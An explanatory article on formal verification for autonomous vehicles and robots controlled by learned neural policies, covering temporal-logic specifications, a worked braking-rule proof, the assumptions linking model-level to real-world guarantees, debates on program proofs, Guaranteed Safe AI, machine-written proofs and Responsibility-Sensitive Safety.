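# Formal guarantees and learned behaviour in autonomous vehicles and robots

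## Specifications, proofs and learned policies

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers first applied it to circuits and computer programs, and later to moving machines such as trains, aircraft, cars and robots. For a moving machine, the proof is about equations that model the machine and its surroundings. Neural networks now make many of the decisions in such machines, and a network's behaviour comes from training on data and rewards, not from instructions written line by line.

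A model-level guarantee is a property proved of a model of the machine, and a real-world guarantee is the same property claimed of the physical machine on a real road or factory floor. Much of the research on safe autonomous vehicles and robots is about getting from the first to the second when a trained network controls the machine.

### The closed loop

An autonomous vehicle repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, software estimates quantities such as speed and distance, a controller selects an action such as a braking force, and the vehicle moves. The movement changes what the sensors measure next. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for a theorem-proving program, draws the loop in the usual terms of control engineering. A controller acts on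 a "plant" (the physical thing under control), disturbances such as road conditions also act on the plant, and sensors feed the result back to the controller.

Small errors can accumulate through feedback. If a car drifts slightly to the left, its view of the road a tenth of a second later is slightly different, and it makes its next decision from that new position. Checking a controller's decisions one at a time therefore does not show whether the car will stay on the road.

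In symbols, the state x of the system might consist of the car's position and speed. The policy π is the function that maps what the machine senses or estimates to the action it takes. The vehicle model f gives the next state from the present state and the action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses this definition for systems whose policy is a neural network, and adds a set of permitted starting states and a set of unsafe states. The system is safe if no run from a permitted starting state enters the unsafe set.

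### Hand-written controllers and learned policies

A hand-written controller can be very short. One of the first in the tutorial by Quesel and colleagues is a cruise control that accelerates if the speed is at or below the target and brakes otherwise. Anyone can read this rule, and a proof about the car can use it as a known fact.

A learned policy contains no such rule. Engineers choose the structure of a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, and a training algorithm sets the weights. In end-to-end driving, a single trained system handles everything from camera input to steering. *DriveZero* (2026) describes this as mapping onboard observations and navigation intent directly to vehicle motion.

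Imitation learning sets the weights from recordings of an expert. Its main method is behaviour cloning, which *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning, with the algorithm adjusting the weights to bring the network's actions as close as possible to the expert's. The trouble is that the recordings are incomplete. Each recorded scene contains only one future, as *DriveZero* points out, even where several actions would have been valid. Dangerous deviations and recoveries are rare, and the states that the network's own mistakes would lead to are missing because the expert did not make those mistakes. *End2Race* (2025) cites a comparison of four imitation methods on miniature racing cars, in which every policy completed the track it had trained on but failed to generalise to new ones.

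Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The designer writes a reward function that scores each step, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm changes the weights to raise the total reward over time. Unlike imitation, this trains the policy on the consequences of its own errors, which is an advantage. But a penalty in the reward function only discourages crashes and does not rule them out. If the score for speed outweighs the penalty for a crash, training will favour speed even when it leads to some crashes. In another racing comparison that *End2Race* cites, policies from reinforcement learning drove faster laps and collided more often.

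Learned policies can still drive well, which is why engineers use them. The driving policy in *DriveZero* learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, in interactive worlds built from logs of real traffic, and ended up driving better than the humans in those logs. But a good score on the situations a policy met in training does not guarantee how it will behave.

### Specifications

A proof requires a specification, which is a precise, checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. "Drive safely" is too vague to be one, because two people could watch the same journey and disagree about whether the car complied.

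Since the machine runs over time, its specification has to deal with time as well. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for the verification of computer programs in 1977, adds a few operators to ordinary logic for this purpose. The two basic ones are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇. Take a run of the system as a sequence of states, one for each step:

- □p holds at a step if p is true at that step and at every later one.
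- ◇p holds at a step if p is true at that step or at some later one.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in an office building. The robot must never be in the conference room while the room is busy (an "always" requirement), must visit the break room at least once ("eventually"), and must keep returning to each of two offices forever. The last requirement combines the two operators as □◇, "always eventually", which means that at every moment another visit to each office still lies ahead.

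Most specifications need both "always" and "eventually", because a car that never leaves its parking space can satisfy "always no collision" without reaching a destination. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore proved that their robots were safe from collisions and, separately, that they could still reach a goal.

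The operators also differ in whether a finite recording can confirm or refute a requirement. One crash refutes "always no collision", but no finite amount of crash-free driving can confirm it. Recording one arrival is enough to confirm that a robot "eventually" reaches its goal, while a recording that ends before the robot arrives can't refute this, because it might still arrive later.

### Testing and verification

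That asymmetry limits what testing can do for safety. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra (1972) said that testing can be very effective at showing that bugs are present but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A test covers only the case that someone ran, whereas verification covers every case the model allows. Mitsch and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle-avoidance program. A test might run one version of the program on a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s, but a single proof can leave the top speed as a symbol V and cover every speed from zero to V, for every value of V.

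Good average performance can hide unsafe behaviour in rare cases. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It did very well in trials, but their analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. They noticed the problem only when they tried to verify the network.

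Field testing has an advantage over proof because it runs the real machine. A proof can rule out errors in the model, but Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether the model is realistic.

### A braking rule and its proof

A car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its brakes can slow it at a rate of b or harder, its motor can speed it up at a rate of at most A, and its controller makes a new decision every T seconds. The car does not reverse. The specification is that the car always has some distance left while it is moving:

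□(v > 0 → d > 0)

Quesel and colleagues prove essentially this for a car approaching a stop sign, and Mitsch and colleagues prove it for robots that drive along curves. Both groups used the theorem prover KeYmaera, but the straight-line case is short enough to prove by hand.

Braking at b, the car needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so its stopping distance is v²/(2b).

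The specification cannot serve as its own induction hypothesis. A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s satisfies d > 0, and it will hit the wall whatever its controller does next. The proof needs a stronger condition, one that stays true at every later step once it is true. Such a condition is an invariant. Here it is that the car still has room to stop:

d ≥ v²/(2b)

The controller follows one rule. It may accelerate for one more cycle only if

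d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

and otherwise it brakes at b or harder. On the right-hand side, vT + AT²/2 is the furthest the car can travel in one cycle, v + AT is the highest speed it can reach by the end of that cycle, and the last term is the stopping distance from that speed. In other words, the car may accelerate if, after a full cycle at maximum acceleration, it could still stop in time.

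The proof is by induction over cycles.

**Start.** The car begins in a state where d ≥ v²/(2b). A car parked anywhere short of the obstacle qualifies.

In a cycle in which the car may accelerate, it has travelled at most vT + AT²/2 by any moment t, so the remaining distance is at least d − vT − AT²/2. By the rule, that is at least (v + AT)²/(2b). The car's speed at t is at most v + AT, so its stopping distance is at most (v + AT)²/(2b). The remaining distance is therefore at least the stopping distance, and the invariant holds throughout the cycle. The same bounds apply if the controller picks a gentler acceleration than A or coasts.

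**A cycle in which the car brakes.** Let m = d − v²/(2b) be the car's spare room. By the induction hypothesis, m ≥ 0 when the cycle begins. The distance d shrinks at the rate v. Since the speed falls at a rate of b or more, the stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at a rate of at least v·b/b = v, so m cannot decrease. If the car stops before the cycle ends, it stays where it is and m remains constant.

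The invariant therefore survives every cycle, whichever branch the controller takes, and so it holds for ever. Whenever v > 0 it gives d ≥ v²/(2b) > 0, which is the specification. ∎

At worst, the proof allows the car to come to a stop in contact with the obstacle. Replacing ≥ with > throughout rules this out, and Mitsch and colleagues use the strict version.

With v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), T = 0.1 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 33.3 m and the threshold is 2 + 0.01 + 34.0, or about 36.0 m. A car 36.1 m away may therefore accelerate. If it accelerates as hard as it can, then one cycle later it is 34.09 m away at 20.2 m/s, with a stopping distance of 34.00 m, which leaves nine centimetres to spare. The threshold at the new speed is 36.7 m, so the car must now brake.

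Slower decisions require much more room. With T = 1 s, the threshold at 20 m/s rises to 61.3 m. Quesel and colleagues warn that a fixed safety margin can't replace the formula. The extra room needed beyond the stopping distance grows with speed, and is 2.7 m at 20 m/s but 5.3 m at 40 m/s.

The proof does not depend on how the controller decides whether to accelerate when it is allowed to, so it covers both cautious and aggressive controllers, provided that they obey the rule. Quesel and colleagues build their models this way so that one proof applies to a family of controllers.

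### A network in place of the rule

Now take out the hand-written rule and put in a trained network that receives d and v and outputs an acceleration. The brakes, the motor and the timing stay as they were, along with everything else the proof assumes about the car and its sensors. What has gone is the proof's one premise about the controller:

*Whenever d is below the threshold, the controller brakes at b or harder.*

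The hand-written controller had this property by construction, because a programmer wrote it into the code. For the network, the property is a conjecture about the output of a large function on infinitely many inputs. Training may well make it true for most of them, since an imitation learner has seen people brake and a reinforcement learner has been penalised for collisions, but neither kind of training guarantees it for every pair of d and v below the threshold.

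A single lapse by the network can cause a collision that none of its later decisions can prevent. Suppose the car is 34 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. The invariant holds, because the car needs 33.3 m to stop, and the rule requires braking. If the network instead outputs zero acceleration for one cycle, a tenth of a second later the car is 32 m away at the same speed. If the brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s² from then on, the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

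The theorem is still true, and any controller that obeys the rule keeps the car off the obstacle. But nobody has shown that this network obeys the rule, so the car has no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee is not evidence that the car is dangerous. The network might brake earlier and more smoothly than the rule requires in every state it meets, but the proof gives no reason to believe that it does.

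Teuber and colleagues tested such a swap in adaptive cruise control, where a car closes in on another driving ahead at constant speed. The invariant is the same, with relative distance and relative speed in place of d and v, and the controller decides at least every 0.1 seconds. They trained a network with four layers of 64 units by reinforcement learning and checked its outputs against a proved rule. The network chose an unsafe action on about 3% of its inputs, and some of those actions led to crashes in the model. This figure is a share of possible inputs, not of time on the road, so it is not an accident rate. They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, the only unsafe region left was at relative distances below 0.08, where an emergency-braking backup could take over. They proved that the network kept to the rule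 everywhere else in the range they analysed. This restored the premise of the guarantee, which then held in the model for a trip of any length.

The missing premise can sometimes be recovered, but this has to be done separately for each network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a set of safety proofs for highway driving, describes two ways to do it: prove that the network satisfies the constraint, or monitor its actions while the car drives and override those that break it.

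## What must be true for a proof to hold on the road

A proof that the network obeys the braking rule covers the car in the equations, which has a fixed braking rate and an exact measurement of its distance from the obstacle. A real car has worn tyres and imperfect sensors, and it drives on roads that get wet. The proof applies to a real car only if the assumptions linking that car to the equations are true.

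Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote this condition as a formula. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, a general term for machines in which software controls something physical:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letters have these meanings:

- m is the model, such as the equations for the braking car.
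- x is the material that engineers used during design, such as training data, calibration logs and trained networks.
- w is the real system, for instance one particular car.
- e is the environment the system meets in operation, including the weather, the light and other people.
- u is the combination of all four, (w, e, m, x).
- Ĝ is the model-level guarantee, which is a property of m and x.
- G is the real-world guarantee, which is a property of w and e.
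- A is the assumption, which is a condition on u.

If the model and the design material satisfy the model-level guarantee, and the assumption is true of the whole combination, then the real system in its environment satisfies the real-world guarantee.

A theorem prover can settle Ĝ without a physical car, but G is a claim about a physical object, and an observation could refute it. Only A covers both the formal and the physical side. One assumption that Li and colleagues discuss, which involves all four components, is that the real system's observations in its environment (w and e) follow the same distribution as the data (x) used to train and calibrate the model (m). If that is false, there is a distribution shift, and a monitor calibrated on the old data no longer has the statistical confidence its designers calculated.

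The simplest assumption that would always do the job is that the model includes everything the real car can do. Any property that holds in every run of the model would then hold for the car as well. Nobody can check such a broad statement directly, so engineers split it up. For the braking rule with the earlier numbers, the parts include:

- When the controller brakes, the car slows at 6 m/s² or harder.
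- The car never accelerates faster than 2 m/s².
- The controller makes a new decision at least every 0.1 seconds, and the decision takes effect at once.
- The distance and speed that the controller receives are correct.
- The obstacle stays where it is.

A proof about a learned policy also requires the network running in the car to give the same outputs as the one the verifier analysed. Rounding differences can make the outputs differ.

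### The braking rule on a wet road

Rain can make the first of these assumptions false. Suppose the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, but the controller still uses the rule proved with b = 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the rule allows the car to accelerate at any distance beyond about 36 m. But the car now needs 50 m just to stop, and putting b = 4 into the formula gives a threshold of about 53 m.

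The car in the earlier example accelerated 36.1 m from the obstacle and had to brake one cycle later, when it was 34.09 m away and moving at 20.2 m/s. On the wet road, it brakes as hard as it can but still hits the obstacle at 11.6 m/s, or about 42 km/h. The controller obeyed the rule in every cycle, and the proof contains no mistake.

The theorem is still true after the collision, but it covers only cars that can slow at 6 m/s², and this car couldn't. A false assumption also doesn't mean that the car will crash. On the same wet road with nothing ahead, it would be safe. Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee, but their formula makes it only part of a sufficient one. Under that formula, if A is false, G may be true or false.

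The engineers could have chosen b = 4 from the start. The premise would then be "4 m/s² or harder", which is true on the dry road too, so one proof would cover both. But the car would need 17 m of extra room at 20 m/s, even on dry days. If they also wanted to cover ice on which the car slows at only 1 m/s², the threshold would rise to about 206 m. A more pessimistic model makes the assumption more likely to be true but the car less useful. Engineers can reduce this loss of usefulness by limiting the conditions in which the car may drive, but the proof then also depends on the assumption that the car is not on ice.

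### The assumptions that researchers write down

To find out which assumptions researchers state, Li and colleagues collected 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which supervises a system while it operates. They looked for explicit guarantees and the conditions attached to them, using terms such as "assume", "provided that" and "subject to". They left out conditions too vague to be clearly violated, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

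They then labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags and grouped the tags into four categories. Because an assumption could have several tags, the percentages are shares of the 637 tag uses, not of the 423 assumptions.

| Category | What it covers | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model represents the system, how well it fits, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
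| Physical | Laws of motion, limits of motors and brakes, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Within the modelling category, the choice of mathematical representation accounts for 35.5% of all tags, the fit between model and machine for 14.3%, and the two tags about neural networks for only 4%. Most papers that included a neural network treated it as a broader type of model, such as a smooth function, without stating what had to be true of the network itself. Li and colleagues point out that when such a guarantee fails, it is unclear whether the network was responsible.

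The low figure for sensing and perception matters more for vehicles. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. Many of the analyses seem to take accurate sensing for granted, but an analysis can state this assumption explicitly. One paper in the survey proves safety only if no more than a stated number of measurements go missing in every window of a given length. An engineer can test that condition on a real sensor.

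Many of the safety guarantees, like the braking proof, also hold only from certain starting states. Li and colleagues don't object to this, but they want authors to report how large the set of starting states is and how its size affects the result.

They also ask for a clearer treatment of chance. Only 14.1% of the language features needed to write the assumptions down had to do with probability or statistics, and papers often replaced random errors with fixed bounds. Where randomness matters, they recommend a guarantee of this form:

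Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the random process of collecting data and Ω is the random variation between runs of the system. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is that at least 95% of such data collections produce a system in which at least 99.9% of runs have the required property. A larger dataset can reduce the chance that the data were misleading, but it does not make an individual run any safer.

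The survey measures what researchers publish, which may differ from what engineers check. Its search favoured papers with explicit guarantees, so it probably includes too much work on modelling and verification and too little on perception and deployment. The labelling was manual, and Li and colleagues warn that some assumptions tagged as mathematical representation may belong elsewhere. Page limits also lead authors to leave things out. The 8.5% is therefore good evidence that published proofs contain little about sensing, but weak evidence about how carefully companies test their sensors.

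### Assumptions that are hard to meet in traffic

Some assumptions are much harder to satisfy than others. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three that verification methods usually need and that real autonomous systems tend to break:

1. The system already has a symbolic description of the world, such as the position of every relevant obstacle to within a known error.
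2. The designer has a model of how every agent makes decisions, including the controlled vehicle and everyone else on the road. The model may allow an agent several actions in each state, but it must include every action the agent might take.
3. The designer has equations of motion accurate enough to predict how each action affects the quantities that matter for safety.

The braking proof depends on all three conditions. It takes the distance d as an input, but a camera supplies pixels, from which d must be estimated. It assumes the obstacle is stationary, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. It also assumes a braking rate that the car did not reach on the wet road.

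Fulton and colleagues tried to relax the first assumption with a program that learned to play the Atari game Road Runner from the screen image. The program located dangerous objects by matching small template pictures against the image, and a monitor derived from a logical formula used those positions to block unsafe moves. The guarantee therefore depended on the template matcher, and they acknowledge that they had no way to ensure that the matcher was reliable. Later work on perception handles this problem by stating error bounds. For the third assumption, Fulton and colleagues gave another version of the program only a list of its possible actions and let it learn what the actions did. It arrived at far better safety constraints than the ones written in advance. They call these experiments exploratory, and the laws of motion are easy to learn in an arcade game because they never change.

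*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first published in 2016) describes the same difficulty from the verifier's side. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. Engineers can usually write down all three for a circuit or a device driver, but for an autonomous car each is a research problem. These are the first three of the paper's five challenges.

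The environment may be the hardest part to model, since in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. The usual remedy is to include more behaviour in the model than can really occur, for example by letting every nearby car swerve or stop dead at any moment. The verifier then reports many collisions that would never happen, and engineers learn little from the results.

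Specifying what property a learned component should have is also hard. Nobody has an exact definition of "looks like a person" to verify an object recogniser against. Seshia and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole vehicle instead, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. The system is hard to model too, because a network has a huge number of parameters and may change as it learns from new data.

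One of the two remaining challenges is to build faster verification algorithms that can generate realistic test data and produce quantitative results as well as yes-or-no ones. The other is to design systems with learned and hand-written parts so that they are correct from the start, and to divide the work between proofs at design time and checks while the system runs.

Seshia and colleagues propose that designers choose assumptions about the environment that the vehicle can monitor while it drives. If an assumption fails, the vehicle can then detect that its guarantee has lapsed. But this warning can come too late, as when a car travelling at 20 m/s detects a slippery road only by braking 34 m from an obstacle. The car could infer poor grip from rain or slight wheel slip well before braking hard, but then the proof depends on a new assumption about how well those signs predict grip.

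### The limits of program proofs

Philosophers and computer scientists were already arguing about this gap in the 1980s, when the concern was missile-defence software. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with an incident in October 1960, when an American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a massive missile attack.

Cantwell Smith argued that a proof of correctness compares two descriptions, a program and a specification, and that both rest on someone's model of the world. Every model leaves things out, as the radar's designers left out the moon. The program acts in the real world, where the omitted things still exist, so a program proved correct can still do something terrible. Logic has a developed theory of how a program relates to a model, but no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world.

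James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) made a related argument about the computer. Mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". In the notation of Li and colleagues, Cantwell Smith was mainly worried about e and Fetzer about w.

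Fetzer's article angered many people in the field. Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, signed a letter that called it ill-informed and accused Fetzer of misunderstanding the purpose of verification. In their view, he had refuted a claim that serious researchers did not make. The logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly in 1989, comparing verification to the rest of applied mathematics. Engineers also prove things about models of bridges, and the results apply to real bridges to the extent that the models match them.

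Some verifiers had said much the same about their own work. Avra Cohn, who proved properties of the design of Viper, a British microprocessor for safety-critical uses, warned that such a proof relates one model of a chip to another. It does not cover the manufactured chip or the designer's intentions.

The critics were right that no proof about m alone establishes G, and the better replies conceded this. Such a proof can still be useful because it reduces an open-ended question ("will the car crash?") to a list of narrower ones, such as how hard the brakes work in the rain. How useful it is depends on how many of the narrower questions somebody can answer. Engineers can answer most of them for a microprocessor from years of manufacturing experience, but for a car in city traffic the list includes how strangers will behave, which is harder to predict.

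### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, proposes a design in which proofs of safety depend on a world model. This model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proposal covers AI in general, and an autonomous vehicle would be one of the simpler cases.

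Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that for the most serious threats no available model of the physical world is detailed enough to support a strong proof. Predicting how a new biological molecule would affect people, for example, would require an understanding of the human body that nobody has, as well as precise measurements of the body's current state. Even a perfect proof would not show that the machine was built and maintained as described.

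Defenders, including Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answer that the model need not be complete. It can cover a limited domain, set wide bounds on uncertain quantities and err on the side of caution. The system can also compare its observations with the model as it operates, and switch to a safe backup when they don't match.

For the braking car this is a reasonable answer, since b = 4 is a cautious bound and engineers can measure whether it is cautious enough. It is less convincing where nobody knows which quantities to bound. Cautious bounds can also make a system useless, as the 206 m gap for ice would, and a backup helps only if it works in the situation the model doesn't cover. The disagreement is about whether a given domain has a model broad enough to include what happens in practice and narrow enough for the system to be useful. Such a model may exist for a warehouse robot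 but not for an AI system advising a government.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with £59 million for its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple led. The original plan was to combine scientific world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build languages and tools for models and proofs, a second would use machine learning to build the models and train verifiable systems, and a third would test the results in real applications.

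ARIA has since changed much of that plan. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it dropped the second phase of the machine-learning part (ARIA, 2025). It had come to think it would probably not select any of the teams, because it expected frontier AI models to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. It moved the money and effort to the tools.

In a 2026 update to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA announced that the applications part of the programme would shift its main focus to cybersecurity. That part had originally aimed to deploy AI in real cyber-physical settings with quantitative guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists cyber-physical control as a possible application, along with software verification and hardware security.

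### Machine-written proofs

Software is the easier place to start, and proofs about it now take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The scale is in the title of Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work took a few weeks. Anthropic notes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

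Claude's proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and every input smaller than 64 MB, rather than a sample. They treat each program as a single-threaded binary on a model of a RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. Under those conditions the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, though it may have other bugs.

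The formula of Li and colleagues applies here as well as to the car. The processor and operating system in the proof are models, and the guarantee holds for a real computer only if that computer behaves like them. Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, and a proof about the patched code doesn't help anyone still running the old version. Still, these assumptions are far easier to meet than a car's, because chip makers build processors to match the RISC-V specification, whereas nobody builds roads and weather to match a vehicle model.

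In the late 1970s Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read it, discuss it and reuse it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. A proof checker answers this objection by making those readers unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker, itself a small program, rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, reports a surge of interest among engineers and attributes it mainly to AI coding, which both produces programs that people don't fully understand and makes them easier to verify.

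The checker does not protect against the problem Cantwell Smith described, because it will accept a valid proof that uses b = 6 whatever the weather. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise a body of code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They agree that the bugs were real, but say a run like that does not establish that the code is correct.

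Making proofs easier to produce would still help vehicle engineers. They need a new proof whenever they retrain a network or change the braking system in a way that alters the model. If a machine can write those proofs overnight, engineers can keep them up to date and try several models, from optimistic to cautious. AI may help to write the models too, as ARIA originally planned. But the value of b for worn tyres on a wet road still has to come from measurements of tyres and roads.

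## Writing down what a vehicle or robot should do

The formula for the braking proof was easy to choose because there was one car, one obstacle and one thing to avoid. For a car driving in town, engineers have to turn a long list of intentions into formulas before they train or prove anything. A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later, because training can produce a network that satisfies the wrong formula and a verifier can then prove that it does.

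### Easy and hard requirements

Distances, speeds and the order of events are the easiest things to specify, because sensors and maps supply the quantities. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that must visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. With ¬ for "not", this is

◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2

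Some orders need another operator, "until", written U. The formula p U q holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. Suppose that a robot in street 5 must keep out of parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4:

□(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

Even here, the formula and the English can differ in meaning. The operator requires q to happen eventually, so a robot that breaks down before reaching street 5 violates the formula even if it never goes near the parking lot, though few people would say it had disobeyed the instruction. Schön and colleagues also translate "visit street 5, then house 4" as ◇(street_5 ∧ ◇house_4). A robot satisfies this formula if it visits house 4, then street 5, then house 4 again, which may not be what the user wanted.

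Other requirements depend on concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what a network should recognise as a car. Requiring the whole vehicle to keep a minimum distance from objects avoids the need for such a definition. For an emergency-braking system, Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, writes this requirement as □(distance > Δ), where Δ is the smallest acceptable gap to an object. In tests of such a system, some of the network's misclassifications were harmless but one was hazardous, a difference that the network's error rate does not show.

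This works as long as the car should treat all objects alike. If it should leave more room for a child than for a traffic cone, the formula needs a term for "child", which somebody has to define.

Courtesy is even harder to specify, because it depends on social norms that no sensor measures. *Algorithmic Ethics*, a 2021 work on the obligations of autonomous vehicles, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

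### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to define this line numerically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they could harm others, and expressed it as five rules: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

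RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but a car that follows its rules can still be in one. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others has no escape if they all close in, and it can be sure of avoiding that position only by staying parked.

For one car following another, RSS gives a minimum gap:

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + a_max·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the gap.
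- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car takes to start braking.
- a_max is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car applies after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. In the worst case, it accelerates at a_max for the whole response time while the front car brakes at b_max. The proof assumes b_max is larger than b_min, so once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at the end. An induction over time extends the result to a whole journey.

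Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m while it reacts, reaches 21 m/s and then needs 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

If the front car is stationary, v_f is zero and the last term disappears. The remaining terms are the threshold from the braking rule, with ρ in place of T, a_max in place of A and b_min in place of b. With these numbers, the threshold is 65.4 m. The RSS formula is therefore the braking rule minus the front car's stopping distance, which depends on that car's brakes.

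### Choosing the parameters

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m. In the same worst case, a rear car that had kept exactly the required gap hits it at 6.3 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a higher b_max makes the assumption more likely to be true. But with an infinite b_max, the car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

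The range of conditions makes that difficult. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Mobileye's owner, Intel, calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking limits. It ranged from 1.4 m, for a follower with excellent brakes and grip behind a leader with poor ones, to 727 m, for a follower on ice behind a leader on a good surface. Copying human drivers doesn't solve this, as calibration studies summarised in *VLM-CASE* (2026) suggest that values fitted to average human driving may be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones.

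Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses, and added an equation for it. The formula's proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than b_min, which is false when the follower has better brakes. Suppose the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader can brake at only 4 m/s², with the other values as in the example. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the follower would stop well behind the leader. But the follower gains on the leader before its brakes take effect, so it needs a gap of 1.9 m to avoid a collision before it stops.

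A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. Koopman and colleagues also suggested dividing this domain into many smaller ones, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving a safe gap for each, to avoid using one worst case everywhere. The uncertainty is then whether the car has selected the right domain.

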